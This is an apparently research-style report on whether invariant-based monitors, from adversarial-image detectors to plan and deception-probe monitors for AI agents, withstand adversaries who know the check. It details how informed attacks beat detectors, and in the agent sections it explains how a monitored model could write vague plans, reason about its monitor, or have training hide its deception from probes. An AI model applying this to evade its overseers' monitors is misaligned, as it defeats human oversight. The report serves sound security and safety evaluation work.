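# Whether invariant-based monitors survive adversaries that know which invariant is checked

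## What is an invariant-based monitor, and what does its adversary know?

An invariant-based monitor checks a system against a condition that holds in normal operation, called the invariant, and raises an alarm when the invariant fails. For example, a shop might compare its till receipts with the cash in the drawer each evening. In machine learning, researchers have built monitors that flag doctored images before a classifier acts on them and, more recently, monitors for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running code, browsing or calling other software.

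A check like this can be good at catching accidents, but it may not stop an adversary who knows the condition and takes care to satisfy it. In the image literature, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated ten detectors (the usual word for monitors in that field) by designing attacks around them.

The word "invariant" comes from software engineering, where it means a condition that stays true however a program runs. *NIC* (2019), short for Neural-network Invariant Checking, applied the idea to neural networks. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons, and the numbers these neurons produce are its activations. NIC checks value invariants, which describe the activations a layer normally produces, and provenance invariants, which describe how active neurons in one layer normally lead to active neurons in the next.

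### The condition and its tolerance

For example, a programming agent might write a plan before fixing a bug: read the failing test, edit one file, and run the tests again. The invariant is that each action matches a step in the plan. If the agent then uploads a password file to an outside server, the monitor flags the upload because it matches no step.

Working systems come close to this. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that intervenes after an agent reasons about its next action but before the action runs. It converts the agent's history into a graph of actions and a sequence of problem-solving phases, and checks both for drift. The monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) runs alongside a language model. It sends each reasoning step, with the original problem and all earlier steps, to a second model that checks for errors such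 as a departure from the goal. The output halts if the second model flags a step.

Another kind of check uses a probe, a small classifier that developers train on a model's activations to detect a property such as deception. Here the invariant is that the probe's reading agrees with the model's output. A model breaks this invariant if it reports "all tests passed" while the probe gives a high score for deception.

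In both checks, the monitor measures the disagreement s(x) in a case x and flags x when s(x) exceeds a tolerance τ. An exact check, such as one that lets the agent write only to the files named in its plan, has τ = 0. Most checks need a tolerance above zero, because honest agents run into bugs they did not foresee and probes misclassify harmless text.

If τ is too low, harmless cases trip the alarm. The share of harmless cases that do is the false positive rate. If an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions a day and its monitor has a false positive rate of 1%, someone has to read 100 false alarms a day. Raising τ reduces that number but also lets an adversary do more without tripping the alarm. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate. Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never flags a natural image, or useless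 if it flags many of them. They ask anyone who proposes a detector to report at least the share of attacks it catches at a 1% false positive rate.

### The adversary's problem

An invariant supports an inference in one direction only. If normal operation always satisfies the condition, a failure shows that something abnormal has happened. It does not follow that everything abnormal breaks the condition. The adversary works in that gap, and the task is a constrained search:

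among all x that reach the goal, find the cheapest one with s(x) ≤ τ.

Spammers were evading known checks by hand long before anyone attacked neural networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how filters looked for words typical of spam, and spammers responded by misspelling those words and adding others typical of legitimate mail. The altered messages met the filter's condition and still delivered the sales pitch.

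A monitor survives if no such x exists, or if every such x requires more resources than the adversary has. Neither is easy to establish. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) observes that an attacker has to demonstrate only one way past a defence, while the defender must show that no attack can succeed.

### Adversarial examples

Researchers could carry out this search by calculation on images. An image classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, from the pixel values. It then converts the logits into probabilities and chooses the class with the highest score. Much of the work uses two small image collections. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object, such as trucks. CIFAR-10 is harder to classify.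 The networks that Carlini and Wagner used classified 99.4% of MNIST images correctly and 91.5% of CIFAR-10 images.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. The attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the attacker picks the wrong answer beforehand, such as making the model classify a picture of a 3 as an 8.

The size of the change is called the distortion, and several norms can measure it. L0 counts the pixels that differ, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L-infinity is the largest change to any one pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives an L0 of 784, an L2 of 2.8 and an L-infinity of 0.1. Turning a single black pixel white gives 1 on all three. The same attack can therefore look large or small depending on the norm, so anyone claiming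 robustness has to name the norm they used.

These norms are an imperfect proxy for "looks the same to a person". In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that real attackers face no such limit. They defend the convention as a good test for failure, because a defence that fails against small changes measured this way will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. Passing the test doesn't show that a defence will hold up under those conditions.

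The attacker finds an adversarial example using gradient descent, the same method used to train the network. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the network's parameters to reduce its error. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image instead. In each round, the attacker calculates how changing each pixel would affect the loss, a chosen measure of failure, then adjusts the pixels slightly in the direction that helps the attack. If the total change exceeds the permitted distortion, the attacker modifies the image to bring it back within the limit. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives 1,000 rounds as an example.

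A variant looks for the smallest change that works. For an original image x, an altered image x′ and a target class t, Carlini and Wagner minimise

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′),

where the first term is the squared L2 distortion. The second, ℓ(x′), is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t, so it falls as t pulls ahead. A floor on ℓ stops the search from chasing more confidence than the attacker wants. The constant c sets the balance: too small and the image barely changes, too large and the distortion balloons. The attacker finds a good value by trial. Logits matter here because probabilities vary by several orders of magnitude during the search, and then no single value of c works.

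A monitor gives the attacker one more condition to meet. If the attacker can also calculate how s(x′) changes with each pixel, they can add a penalty for exceeding τ to the formula they are already minimizing and use gradient descent to work on both conditions at once. Carlini and Wagner ask researchers who propose a detector to run this kind of attack against it themselves.

### What the adversary knows

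Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge adversary attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge adversary knows the detection scheme and how it is trained, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This adversary can train a substitute on similar data and attack that instead, because adversarial examples made for one model often fool another. A perfect-knowledge adversary knows the detector and all its parameters, and can try to fool the classifier and detector together.

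The terms for what an attacker knows are not settled. Biggio and Roli use "zero knowledge" for an attacker who can query a system but has no inside information about it, though even this attacker knows what task the system performs and roughly what data it learned from. In *RAID* (Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz, 2020), a "white-box" adversary knows the whole neural network but may be "static", meaning unaware of the detector. A detector can therefore pass a white-box test without being tested against an attacker who knows about it. This report uses "white-box" more strictly, for an attacker who knows the model and the monitor in full, including their parameters. An adaptive attack is one designed after the defence is fixed, using knowledge of how the defence works.

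Security researchers routinely assume that the adversary knows how a defence works. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued for open design in computer systems in a 1975 paper, which Levchenko (2017) reprints for students in *Principles*. They said that an open design lets many reviewers look for flaws and lets sceptical users check the system for themselves, and that secrecy is unrealistic for a widely distributed system. They also noted an opposing view, common among people used to military security, that a secret design may make attacks harder and, above all, more likely to be caught. This view has some force for monitors, because an intruder who does not know what triggers the alarm may well trigger it.

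Carlini and colleagues consider a defender's secret legitimate if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn fresh for each input meet both requirements, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second because anyone can recover it by subtraction. The choice of invariant is a poor secret by this standard. An operator can retrain a probe in an afternoon, but the monitor will still compare a probe with the output, and every alarm reveals a little about that comparison.

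Carlini and colleagues call testing against attackers who are unaware of the defence an "absolute bare-minimum". Carlini and Wagner included such tests in 2017 only to show that some detectors failed even against these attackers, and they now discourage others from citing their paper to justify this kind of testing.

### Three adversaries

Debates about monitors for AI tend to merge three adversaries that differ in what they can compute and what they can change.

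The outsider crafts inputs, like the attackers studied in the image literature. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists six attacker capabilities, including control over test inputs, training data or model parameters, and the ability to send queries. Altering a photograph requires only control over test inputs, as does planting instructions in a web page that an agent will later read. With white-box knowledge, the outsider can run gradient descent through the model and monitor offline for as long as their hardware allows, and submit only the finished input. This is harder for text than for images because words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. After submitting the input, the outsider has no further control over what happens inside the model.

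In the agent example, the monitored model writes the plan and picks the action, so it supplies both sides of the comparison, and a vague enough plan will cover almost any action. It has less control over what the probe reads, because it chooses its words but cannot directly set the activations that produce them. In ordinary use it cannot compute gradients through itself or the probe, and it may get few attempts, since operators can shut it down after an alarm. It can still reason about the monitor from a description in its instructions or from published papers in its training text. An agent that obtained a copy of its own weights and some spare hardware could also run the outsider's calculations.

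A training process has no aims, but it has the widest reach because over thousands of updates it can alter every activation that the probe reads. Developers who use reinforcement learning score a model's outputs and adjust its parameters towards higher scores. If passing the check raises the score, the process favours any adjustment that makes the check pass. Some of these adjustments make the model more honest, but others move the activations to where the probe no longer detects the deception, and both kinds get the same reward. The process needs no description of the monitor because the reward already includes the verdict. Developers can reduce this pressure by leaving the verdict out of the reward, a remedy they lack against outsiders. Even then, some pressure remains if they discard each version of the model that the monitor flags and keep the versions that pass.

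"Knowing the invariant" therefore means something different for each adversary. An outsider needs the monitor's parameters or a good substitute for them. The model needs a description of the invariant accurate enough to act on. A training process needs only a reward that depends on the check.

### The cost of faking

Researchers can measure what an adversary gives up to fake the invariant, meaning to satisfy it and still reach the goal. For images, the usual measure is extra distortion. Researchers find the smallest change that makes the attack succeed, with and without the monitor, and compare the averages. They can also fix the permitted distortion and measure how often the attack still succeeds. Carlini and colleagues define both measures formally.

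Computing time also limits an attacker, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts computational effort as part of an attacker's capability. How much of a limit it is depends on the attacker's resources. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities. That may be adequate against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second can try them all in under half a second. An attacker who must query a live system also risks being detected with each query.

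Some adversaries must give up part of their goal to evade a monitor. Biggio and Roli note that a malware author can rewrite a program to look harmless, but the rewritten program must still do its damage. An agent under a plan check faces a similar constraint. If it can steal data only through steps that fit a believable plan for fixing a bug, it may have to steal less, steal more slowly, or give up. Distortion does not measure this loss, which may be the most important one for monitors of agents.

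All these figures are upper bounds on the true cost, which is the cost of the best possible attack. Carlini and colleagues describe that cost as usually intractable to compute exactly, so researchers report the cost of the best attack they found, which a better attack could lower.

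## How did the first image detectors fare against attackers who knew them?

By early 2017 no defence reliably made classifiers label adversarial examples correctly, so several research groups tried the seemingly easier task of detecting altered images and refusing to classify them. Seven papers proposed ten such detectors within about a year. Some caught nearly every adversarial image in simple tests, but Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten.

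### The design of the study

Three of the ten detectors used a second neural network trained to tell natural images from adversarial ones. Three used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which a set of images varies. Two applied other statistical tests. The last two ran the classifier with random changes or on a blurred image, on the assumption that this would stop adversarial examples from working. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt seven of the detectors from the papers because the code was not public, even after they asked for it. A rebuilt detector may perform worse than the original, and they found one very hard to train.

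They tested each detector first against an attacker unaware of it and then against one with full knowledge of it. They tried an attacker with partial knowledge only where the unaware attacker had failed and the fully informed one had succeeded, because the answer was already clear in the other cases. All the attacks were targeted, and they measured how much the attacks changed the images by the mean L2 distortion of the adversarial examples found.

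Six of the ten detectors were much weaker than their designers believed, even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Many of the original tests had used older, weaker attacks. A detector that read the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of the images those attacks produced, but against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of natural images. Another detector applied principal component analysis to the inner layers in several stages and rejected an image if any stage flagged it. It rejected 92% of natural images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. A statistical test that compared whole batches of images could not tell 100 adversarial digits from 100 natural ones, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000 images.

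Those failures show that the detectors were poor, but little about how much knowing the invariant helps an attacker. The detectors that did well at this stage are the informative cases. On MNIST, a classifier retrained with an extra "adversarial" class caught 98.5% of the attacks, and a separate detector network caught 98%.

### Treating "detected" as one more class

Extending the basic attack with a penalty for being flagged can fail when the detector's score varies far more or far less than the logits do. No single value of the constant c then balances the terms, and the search stalls.

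Carlini and Wagner instead merged the two models into one. Suppose the classifier has N classes with logits Z_F(x), and the detector has a score Z_D(x) that is positive when it flags the image. They defined a new function G with N + 1 classes, the last of which means "detected":

G(x)_i = Z_F(x)_i for each ordinary class i,

G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) · max_j Z_F(x)_j.

For example, suppose an altered picture of a 3 gets a logit of 10 for "8" and 6 for "3". A detector score of 0.5 gives the extra class a logit of 15, so G outputs "detected", while a score of −0.5 gives it 5, so G outputs "8". Any altered 3 that G labels "8" has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

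The attacker can run the original attack on G as if it were an ordinary classifier, with "8" as the target. At each step, the loss compares the target's score with that of the highest-scoring other class. If that class is "3", the step changes the pixels to raise the score for "8" relative to "3". If it is "detected", the step lowers the detector's score. Multiplying by the largest logit keeps the "detected" class on the same scale as the others, so the attacker can use one value of c throughout.

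This attack succeeded every time against the separate detector network, and it also defeated the detector that read inner layers. The retrained classifier already had an extra class for the attacker to avoid, so the basic attack worked without the construction and succeeded 100% of the time.

### What each detector cost the attacker

The table gives the mean L2 distortion that Carlini and Wagner needed with and without each check, when they knew the check in full.

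| Images | Check | Without the check | With the check | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Retraining with an adversarial class | 2.05 | 2.26 | 1.10 |
| MNIST | Separate detector network | 2.05 | 2.31 | 1.13 |
| MNIST | Kernel density | 2.05 | 3.81 | 1.86 |
| MNIST | Dropout randomness | 2.05 | 3.68 | 1.80 |
| MNIST | Blurring | 2.05 | no increase | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Detector reading inner layers | 0.169 | 0.227 | 1.34 |
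| CIFAR-10 | Dropout randomness | not stated | 1.1 | about 5 |

The ratios can mislead without the absolute sizes. Even after a 34% rise, the distortion on a CIFAR-10 image is 0.227, equivalent to shifting every colour value by about one level out of 255, which nobody would see. On MNIST, people begin to notice something wrong at a distortion of around 3.8.

Blurring is the clearest example of a check that stops only attackers who don't account for it. It replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 block around it. When the attacker was unaware of the blur, 80% of the barely successful adversarial examples stopped working, and keeping them working took three times the distortion. But a blur is equivalent to one more layer at the front of the network, so Carlini and Wagner could run gradient descent through the blur and the classifier together, and they no longer needed the extra distortion.

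The kernel density check compares an image's activations in the network's last hidden layer with those of training images that carry the same label, and flags the image if its activations lie too far from theirs. To beat it on images of digits, Carlini and Wagner first made an ordinary adversarial example and then adjusted it until its density score was higher than that of half the training images. The attack worked just as well when the attacker had only a separate 5% of the training set instead of the defender's data. On CIFAR-10 the check failed even without the adjustment step, because in 80% of cases the adversarial image already had a higher density score than the original.

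Keeping the model's parameters secret helped more than retraining it to detect attacks. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half, attacked a model trained on one half, and tested the resulting images on a model trained on the other. Against an undefended model, the attack succeeded 98% of the time at a distortion of 5.1, compared with 2.05 for an attacker who could see the parameters. Retraining the model with a class for adversarial images raised the distortion only to 5.3, with the same success rate.

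Carlini and Wagner found that five of the ten detectors gave no gain in robustness, three gave a slight gain, and two gave a gain only on simple data. Dropout is hard to place in these groups because its largest relative gain came on CIFAR-10, the harder dataset. They call it the only one of the ten they did not completely break, although the CIFAR-10 images that evaded it still looked unaltered.

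### A check that described the dataset

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a check based on principal component analysis of the pixels. The method ranks directions of variation from most to least important, and any MNIST image is a weighted sum of 784 of them. The invariant is that the weights on the last directions stay near zero, which holds for natural digits, while adversarial examples have noticeably larger weights there.

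Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect on MNIST and looked for its cause. The makers of MNIST had centred each digit on a larger grid, which left the border pixels blank in nearly every image. Pixels that never vary end up in the last principal components, and the final 74 of these account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. An ordinary attack has no constraint against changing border pixels, so it alters them slightly along with all the others, and the check was in effect detecting those changes.

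Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank margins. MNIST images do have blank margins, so marks there did show that someone had tampered with the image. But blank margins have no connection with what makes an image fool a classifier, so an attacker could leave them blank without giving up anything needed to fool it.

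Carlini and Wagner used a related defence to measure how much harder an attack becomes when it is confined to the leading components. Arjun Bhagoji and colleagues had proposed classifying digits from only the first K components, so that changes to the rest have no effect. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such models with different values of K. Fooling the best one, which used 25 components, took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the model that used all 784. But these were simple fully connected networks, and almost any standard convolutional network, the usual design for images, was harder to fool with no defence at all. Applying the same restriction to the input of a convolutional network did not make it any harder to fool. Attackers can therefore confine themselves to the leading components, which the Hendrycks and Gimpel check does not cover, without needing measurably more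 distortion.

If the original tests had used only MNIST, an effect of the images' blank borders would have looked like a property of adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner advise against evaluating any defence on MNIST alone. The kernel density result supports their advice, since that detector was among the best on MNIST but useless on CIFAR-10.

### Averaging the attack over the randomness

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons on each pass through the network. Reuben Feinman and colleagues kept it on after training and used it as a check. The hope was that a natural image would get the same answer whichever neurons were off, while an adversarial example would get answers that varied. In Carlini and Wagner's version the detector runs the network L = 30 times and computes

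U(x) = (1/L) Σ ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) Σ F_r(x)‖²,

where F_r(x) is the list of class probabilities on one random pass. This is the variance of the probabilities, summed over the classes. If all 30 passes agree, U is zero. The detector flags the image when U exceeds a tolerance τ, which they set at 0.02 on MNIST.

Against Carlini and Wagner's standard attack, which made no attempt at evasion, the check caught 75% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. They then tried the method that had beaten the detector networks, adding a "detected" class whose score rises with U(x) − τ. This attack failed, as the check still caught 60% of the adversarial examples.

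Carlini and Wagner traced the search's poor results to a flaw in their own attack, where less persistent evaluators might have reported a partly robust defence. U depends on probabilities rather than logits, so its size varies too widely for any single value of c to work. Gradient descent was therefore missing images that satisfied the check.

Their second attack ignored U altogether. They drew K fixed copies of the network, each with a different set of neurons switched off, and added up the ordinary loss over all of them:

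ℓ′(x′) = ℓ_{Z_1}(x′) + … + ℓ_{Z_K}(x′).

If an attacker produces an image that every one of these copies classifies as "8", the next random copy will very probably classify it as "8" too, and the variance will be close to zero. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The check measured stability correctly, but the attacker had produced an image whose wrong classification was stable.

The attack required the higher distortion shown in the table, 3.68 on MNIST and about five times the usual figure on CIFAR-10. Making an image that fools many variants of a network at once is nearly as hard as making one that fools a network the attacker has never seen. Such images also work well on unseen networks. On MNIST, 90% of them fooled a model trained on different data, and increasing the distortion by a further 15% raised this to 98%.

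Athalye and colleagues describe the general form of the method, called expectation over transformation. Suppose a defence applies a random transformation t, drawn from a distribution T, before the classifier f sees the image. The attacker optimises the average result over T, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ E_{t∼T} f(t(x)) = E_{t∼T} ∇f(t(x)).

In practice the attacker draws a few fresh transformations at each step and averages their gradients. The attacker needs to know only the distribution of t, not which t the defender will draw, so drawing a new one for every image does not prevent the attack.

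Athalye and colleagues used averaging against two randomised classifiers proposed as robust. One switched off neurons at random in each layer, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging over ten random draws per step reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% within an L-infinity distortion of 0.031, about 8 levels out of 255. The other randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging reduced its accuracy to 0.0% within a fixed distortion limit, even though Athalye and colleagues counted a success only when the classifier was wrong on all ten random draws. Both classifiers, though not detectors, relied on attackers being unable to cope with randomness, as the dropout check did.

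### Image defences since 2017

For almost a decade, later defences have repeated the pattern of the ten detectors. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018 and found that seven deprived attackers of useful gradients but did not remove the adversarial examples. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. A 2020 re-test of thirteen more defences had much the same result. By 2025, later work had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, according to Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) in *AutoAdvExBench*. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the slow progress to evaluations that lack rigour.

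One defence, adversarial training, has held up within limits. It generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. This changes the classifier instead of monitoring it, but the results show what can be achieved on the underlying problem. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues found that the best-known version was 47% accurate on CIFAR-10 under attacks with an L-infinity limit of 0.031, and they could not refute its designers' claims. The most robust model in *VanillaBench*, a survey by Bunzel (2026), reaches 75.28% under almost the same limit, so it still gets about a quarter of images wrong under attack. It also makes more mistakes on unaltered images, classifying 93.6% correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model. The 98 models in its category average 53% under attack.

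Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric reason for the difficulty. They took the images that a standard network confidently assigns to one class and estimated how many independent directions those images vary in. For CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, they found about 3,060 directions, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. If the set of images that a network accepts as "cat" fills nearly the whole space, every picture of a truck lies close to some image in that set. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller sets, but even the most robust network's set varied in far more directions than natural images do. A simplified mathematical model supports this correlation, but it does not prove that the size of the set causes the vulnerability.

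Detectors still do worse against attackers who target the check than against those who ignore it, as Carlini and Wagner found. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, built a detector that measures how strongly an image matches a bank of general text descriptions. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random natural one, so guessing would score 50%. On CIFAR-10, with one standard model, the detector scored about 99% against three ordinary attacks, and between 77% and 82% once the attacks took the detector into account. A kernel density check of the kind that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017 scored between 65% and 73% under the same informed attacks.

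In *Learning to Verify* (November 2026), the same two researchers trained a second network, the verifier, on attacks aimed at the verifier itself, and set it to flag about 5% of natural images. Four standard detectors, each facing an attack designed for it, let through 97% to 100% of successful adversarial examples. The verifier let through 51% to 57% under an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Almost all of the gain came from training on attacks aimed at the verifier. Without that step, the share it let through on CIFAR-10 rose to 99.8%.

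The improvement did not carry over to every kind of change. Under an L2 attack, which was not part of the verifier's training, about 95% of adversarial examples got past it on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. This may be partly because the attack was allowed larger changes. Its L2 limit was 3.0, whereas the largest change that the L-infinity limit allows on images of that size has an L2 length of about 1.7. On STL-10, which has larger images, the same L2 limit is tighter relative to the image, and only 38% got through. The detector was still far from reliable, since it missed half of the attacks it was trained to catch. This fits a theorem Florian Tramèr published in 2022, which shows that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

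Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that no current defence combines scalability, guarantees and practical robustness. In their assessment, adversarial training scales poorly to large models, protects only against the kind of change it trained on, and lowers accuracy. Certified defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but they need a great deal of computation, and the guarantee typically doesn't cover all the changes that are too small for people to notice.

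They also show that the problem affects commercial products. Using an attack method known for about a decade, they altered images to fool publicly available vision models, then gave the images to systems they could not see inside, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. They made hundreds of attempts to get six such systems to mistake one person for another or pass forbidden images, with success rates ranging from 22% to 100%.

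Finding a way past a new defence used to require an expert's time, but AI agents can now do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether agents can read a paper that proposes an image defence, study its code and produce images that defeat it. In the March 2025 version, the best agent broke 21% of the real research defences. The later conference version reports 37% for a combination of agents, and 87% for simplified defences written as teaching exercises. Newer models have since overtaken the ones those agents used, so the current figures are probably higher. Designers therefore have less reason each year to assume that nobody will take the trouble to attack their detector.

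## Does it help to compare a model's answers across altered or partial inputs?

Researchers have tried many other forms of the idea behind the dropout and blurring checks, which is to run the model on several versions of the same input and raise an alarm if the answers disagree. The versions may be noisy, simplified or cut short. Such a check doesn't need past attacks to learn from, and it exploits the fact that the adversarial examples produced by standard attacks are often fragile. An adversary who knows about the check has to find an input whose wrong answer is as stable across these versions as a correct answer would be.

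### Thirteen defences tested again

Much of the evidence comes from the 2020 re-test by Tramèr and colleagues, who chose thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences to cover a range of ideas. Almost none of the defences re-examined in 2017 had faced an adaptive attack from their own designers. By 2018 about a third had, and nearly all of these thirteen had. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen. They wrote to all the designers, and those of twelve defences replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

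Most of the defences described as "circumvented" added no robustness, but one set of adversarially trained detectors still had 37% accuracy under attack, down from 55%.

The re-test needed no new techniques. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, or had combined so many objectives in one loss function that gradient descent could not meet them all. Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks and fitted each one to its defence. Their results cast doubt on any low success rate that designers report for their own adaptive attacks, because a low rate can result from a weak attack as well as a strong defence.

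### Adding noise

Adding a little random noise to a photograph of a truck leaves a good classifier's logits roughly the same, and it still labels the photograph "truck". Adding noise to an adversarial example tends to undo part of the attack, and the logits drift back towards the true class. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) uses this drift to detect adversarial examples.

Write z(x)_i for the logit of class i on image x, and y for the class the model predicts. For every other class i, the check computes

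D_i(x) = E_δ[(z(x+δ)_i − z(x+δ)_y) − (z(x)_i − z(x)_y)],

where E_δ is the average over random noise δ. It flags the image if any D_i exceeds a tolerance set for that pair of classes. Against attackers unaware of it, the check caught 99.1% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and flagged 0.2% of natural images. It did slightly better still on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. Roth and colleagues also tried an informed attack that averaged over 100 noisy copies of the image at each step. The check still caught 71.4%, at a false positive rate of 4.5%.

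Tramèr and colleagues worked out why that attack had done so badly by splitting the formula in two:

D_i(x) = s₁ + s₂, with

s₁ = E_δ[z(x+δ)_i − z(x+δ)_y],

s₂ = z(x)_y − z(x)_i.

s₂ is the predicted class's lead over class i on the submitted image, and s₁ is the average lead after adding noise, with its sign reversed. Their sum is how much the noise reduces the lead on average. It can be large because noise often changes the answer, which raises s₁, or because the model was abnormally confident on the submitted image, which raises s₂.

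The invented numbers below show how this works for a check with a tolerance of 2.

| Image | Lead without noise (s₂) | Average lead with noise (−s₁) | Lead lost (s₁ + s₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural image | 7 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| Attack that seeks the smallest change | 0.1 | −3 | 3.1 |
| Attack that seeks the most confidence | 35 | 13 | 22 |
| The same, averaged over noise | 35 | 30 | 5 |
| Attack that copies natural logits | 7 | 6 | 1 |

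An attack that looks for the smallest change stops as soon as the wrong class wins, so its images lie close to the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes class, and noise easily switches the answer back. An attack that uses its whole distortion allowance to maximise confidence has the opposite problem, because it gives the wrong class a far larger lead than any natural image has. Averaging over noise, as Roth and colleagues did, makes the wrong answer more stable but does not limit the confidence.

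The last row describes logit matching. Tramèr and colleagues picked a natural image x_t from another class and searched within the permitted distortion for an image x′ that minimised

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖².

This is a form of feature matching, which Sara Sabour and colleagues published in 2016. The technique changes an input so that its internal representation matches that of a natural input from another class. Here, the representation is the list of logits. If a picture of a truck has the logits of an ordinary cat picture, the classifier labels it "cat" with ordinary confidence.

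Logit matching fooled the classifier every time within an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and the check caught only 17% of the images. Roth and colleagues had also proposed a version that combined ten sources of noise, which looks stricter but caught only 10%. Each extra source gives natural images another chance to be flagged, so the tolerances have to be looser to keep the false positive rate the same. Tramèr and colleagues then applied the matching objective to noisy copies of the image as well, and the check caught none of the resulting images, so it flagged natural images more often than adversarial ones.

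In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) had independently developed much the same attack. They recorded the average logits of natural images in each class, with and without noise, and searched for adversarial examples that matched both averages. The check caught at most 2.2% of these at a false positive rate of 5%. When they instead averaged an ordinary attack over noise, the check still caught between 49% and 88% of the images, depending on the amount of noise.

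Hosseini and colleagues also tried to repair the check by replacing its fixed formula with a small neural network that took the logits with and without noise as input. They trained the network on images from their own matching attack. It then caught 62.7% of such images, but only 1.7% once the attacker targeted the new network directly. Repeated rounds of new attacks and retraining raised the figure to 2.9%. They concluded that statistics of the logits cannot separate natural from adversarial images, although they tested only one classifier on one dataset. In 2026 Vashagh and Razavi-Far had much more success with training on attacks aimed at the detector, as their verifier caught nearly half. One possible reason the repaired check did poorly is that it used only 20 numbers per image, all of which the attacker could copy from natural images.

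Logit matching may be much harder against an adversarially trained classifier. Tramèr and colleagues cite work showing that small changes to an image rarely give it the logits of another class on such a model, and they expect their attack to fail there. They left open how well the noise check would work on a robust classifier. If it worked well, the main reason would be the classifier, because the invariant would be hard to fake only where the model's logits are already hard to change.

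### Two conditions said to exclude each other

In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) tried to block the way attackers evade noise checks. They started from the observation that random noise hardly ever changes a good classifier's answer on a natural image, yet an attacker using gradients can change it in a few steps. A natural image therefore lies close to a decision boundary, but only in a few directions that random noise is unlikely to take.

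Their detector tests for both properties. It adds noise to the image and measures how much the class probabilities change. It also runs its own attack on the image and counts the steps needed to change the label. If the probabilities change too much or the count is too high, it flags the image. To make an image withstand noise, an attacker has to push it deep into the wrong class, and changing its label then takes many steps. The designers therefore believed that an image made to pass one test would fail the other.

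Their measurements appeared to support this. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures with an objective designed partly to pass the noise test. After about 100 attack steps, the altered images withstood noise as well as natural ones did, but at about the same point they began to need more further steps than natural images to change class. By 400 attack steps, the middle 40% of these step counts for altered images hardly overlapped with the middle 40% for natural images.

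They then gave the attacker a formula with four terms: one to fool the classifier, one to withstand noise, and two to stay within reach of a decision boundary. Averaged over 1,000 images, the first term fell and levelled off within about 50 steps, while the noise term rose and then returned to its starting level, which means the attack had satisfied the noise test. But the term for staying close to the boundaries of other classes never fell far enough. Changing the step size only changed which test caught more attacks. At a false positive rate of 20%, with small steps, the noise test caught 59% of one set of attacks and the step-count test caught 21%. With steps ten times larger, they caught 7% and 72%. In the worst case for the defender, the full detector caught 49% of attacks on ImageNet at a false positive rate of 20%, and 26% at a rate of 10%.

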